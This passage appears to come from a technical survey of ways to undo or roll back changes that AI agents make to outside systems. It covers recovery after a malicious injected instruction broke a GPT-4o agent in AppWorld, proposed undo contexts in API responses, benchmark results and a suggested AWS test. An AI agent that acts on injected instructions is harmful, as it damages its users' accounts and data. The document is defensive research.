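The full procedure was tested on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications such as email and music streaming. The misled agent only read data in these tests, so recovery meant restarting it from an earlier point in its conversation. An agent using GPT-4o scored 35.3% without interference and 0% after a malicious instruction. Recovery raised its score to 27.5% when the small trained model handled it and to 32.5% when GPT-4o did.

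These results don't show whether the system can undo a write, because it doesn't run the inverse calls. It hands every write to a person, including those it has classed as reversible. El Hamraoui and colleagues plan to add a step that runs the calls. They also suggest checking each proposed reversal against the documentation during training.

### Undo information in the API's response

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that accepts instructions in ordinary language, proposes that outside services supply undo information so that nobody has to infer it. The service that carries out a call already has access to what the call replaced. The developers of each service would write an undo routine for every operation that can have one. Each response would then include an undo context, which contains what the caller needs to start the undo and any limits on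 it, such as a deadline.

If AWS adopted this for `DeleteRoute`, the log entry might look like this:

```
requestParameters:  routeTableId rtb-0ab7,
                    destinationCidrBlock 0.0.0.0/0
responseElements:   _return true,
                    undoContext (id undo-0f1,
                                 expires 22 September 10:00)
```

The entry still wouldn't show the route's target, but it wouldn't need to, because AWS would have kept the target. Compute Optimizer's event identifier already works much like this for the two changes that service makes.

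A service that calls other services would combine their undo contexts into one. For example, if a single request deletes a database that can be recovered for seven days and a disk that can be recovered for 48 hours, the combined context would expire after 48 hours, because the caller can't reverse the whole request after that.

Gyawali and colleagues note that a cloud API might undo an action but not the payment for it, and that some calls can't be undone at all. The undo context arrives with the response, so any warning it contains comes after the call has run. A dry run could give the warning earlier. Patil and colleagues suggest extending dry runs to show the state that a call would produce, so that a user can approve it first. The undo routine would also have to check for later changes by other people, because the service issues the undo context before anyone has made them.

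The proposal would require providers, rather than customers, to write the routines and store the old values. Gyawali and colleagues have not built or tested it. Until a provider builds it, the nearest equivalent is a script that writes an undo file before each change.

### How the tests differ from a live account

Of the systems that researchers have measured, only NSync worked with real cloud resources and real log entries:

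| System | Test setting | What the test measured | Inverse calls run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoEx | None reported | Nothing | No measured results |
| NSync | Real AWS deployments with CloudTrail | Correct updates to Terraform files | None |
| POLAR | Simulated customer service | Completed tasks | None |
| El Hamraoui and colleagues' system | Simulated applications, reads only | Completed tasks after a restart | None |
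| NaSh's undo contexts | None | Nothing | None |

Simulated services leave out much of what makes a cloud undo difficult. POLAR can read the complete current state of τ²-bench from one database, whereas a program working in an AWS account has to request each resource separately, and dependencies can block a deletion. NSync's tests were more realistic, but Yang and colleagues made the changes by applying Terraform files. An agent working from the command line may make more false starts and leave a messier log.

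Recovery seems to be harder for agents than the original task. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that includes cloud and database workflows, measures the two abilities separately. In its main test of 12 tasks, agents passed 83.5% of the control runs, which test whether they can do the task at all, and recovered successfully in 46.7% of the cases where they passed the control. In a small simulated test on one cloud workflow and one database workflow, a script queried the remote system to check whether an earlier request had taken effect. It avoided a redundant retry in all 40 cases. An undo program faces the same uncertainty after a timeout, and such a query is easy to add to it.

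Few researchers have worked on undoing changes in outside systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found some kind of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes systems that only correct the agent's own memory, and rollback of outside effects was even rarer.

None of these systems has been tested on the whole task of reading an agent's calls from CloudTrail, sending the inverse calls to a live account and comparing the result with the before-state. None of the tests used Google Cloud's logs. On AWS, a researcher could start with NSync's test setup by applying one of its 372 changes, giving a model the log entries, letting the model send calls to the test account, and using Terraform to compare the account with the original files. The researcher should also read the resources directly, because Terraform would miss leftover resources that it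 doesn't manage. Harder cases would include an overwrite whose old value is missing from the log, a deletion with no backup, and a colleague's change made after the agent's. For the deletion, the model should pass if it reports that the data is lost and fail if it creates an empty replacement.
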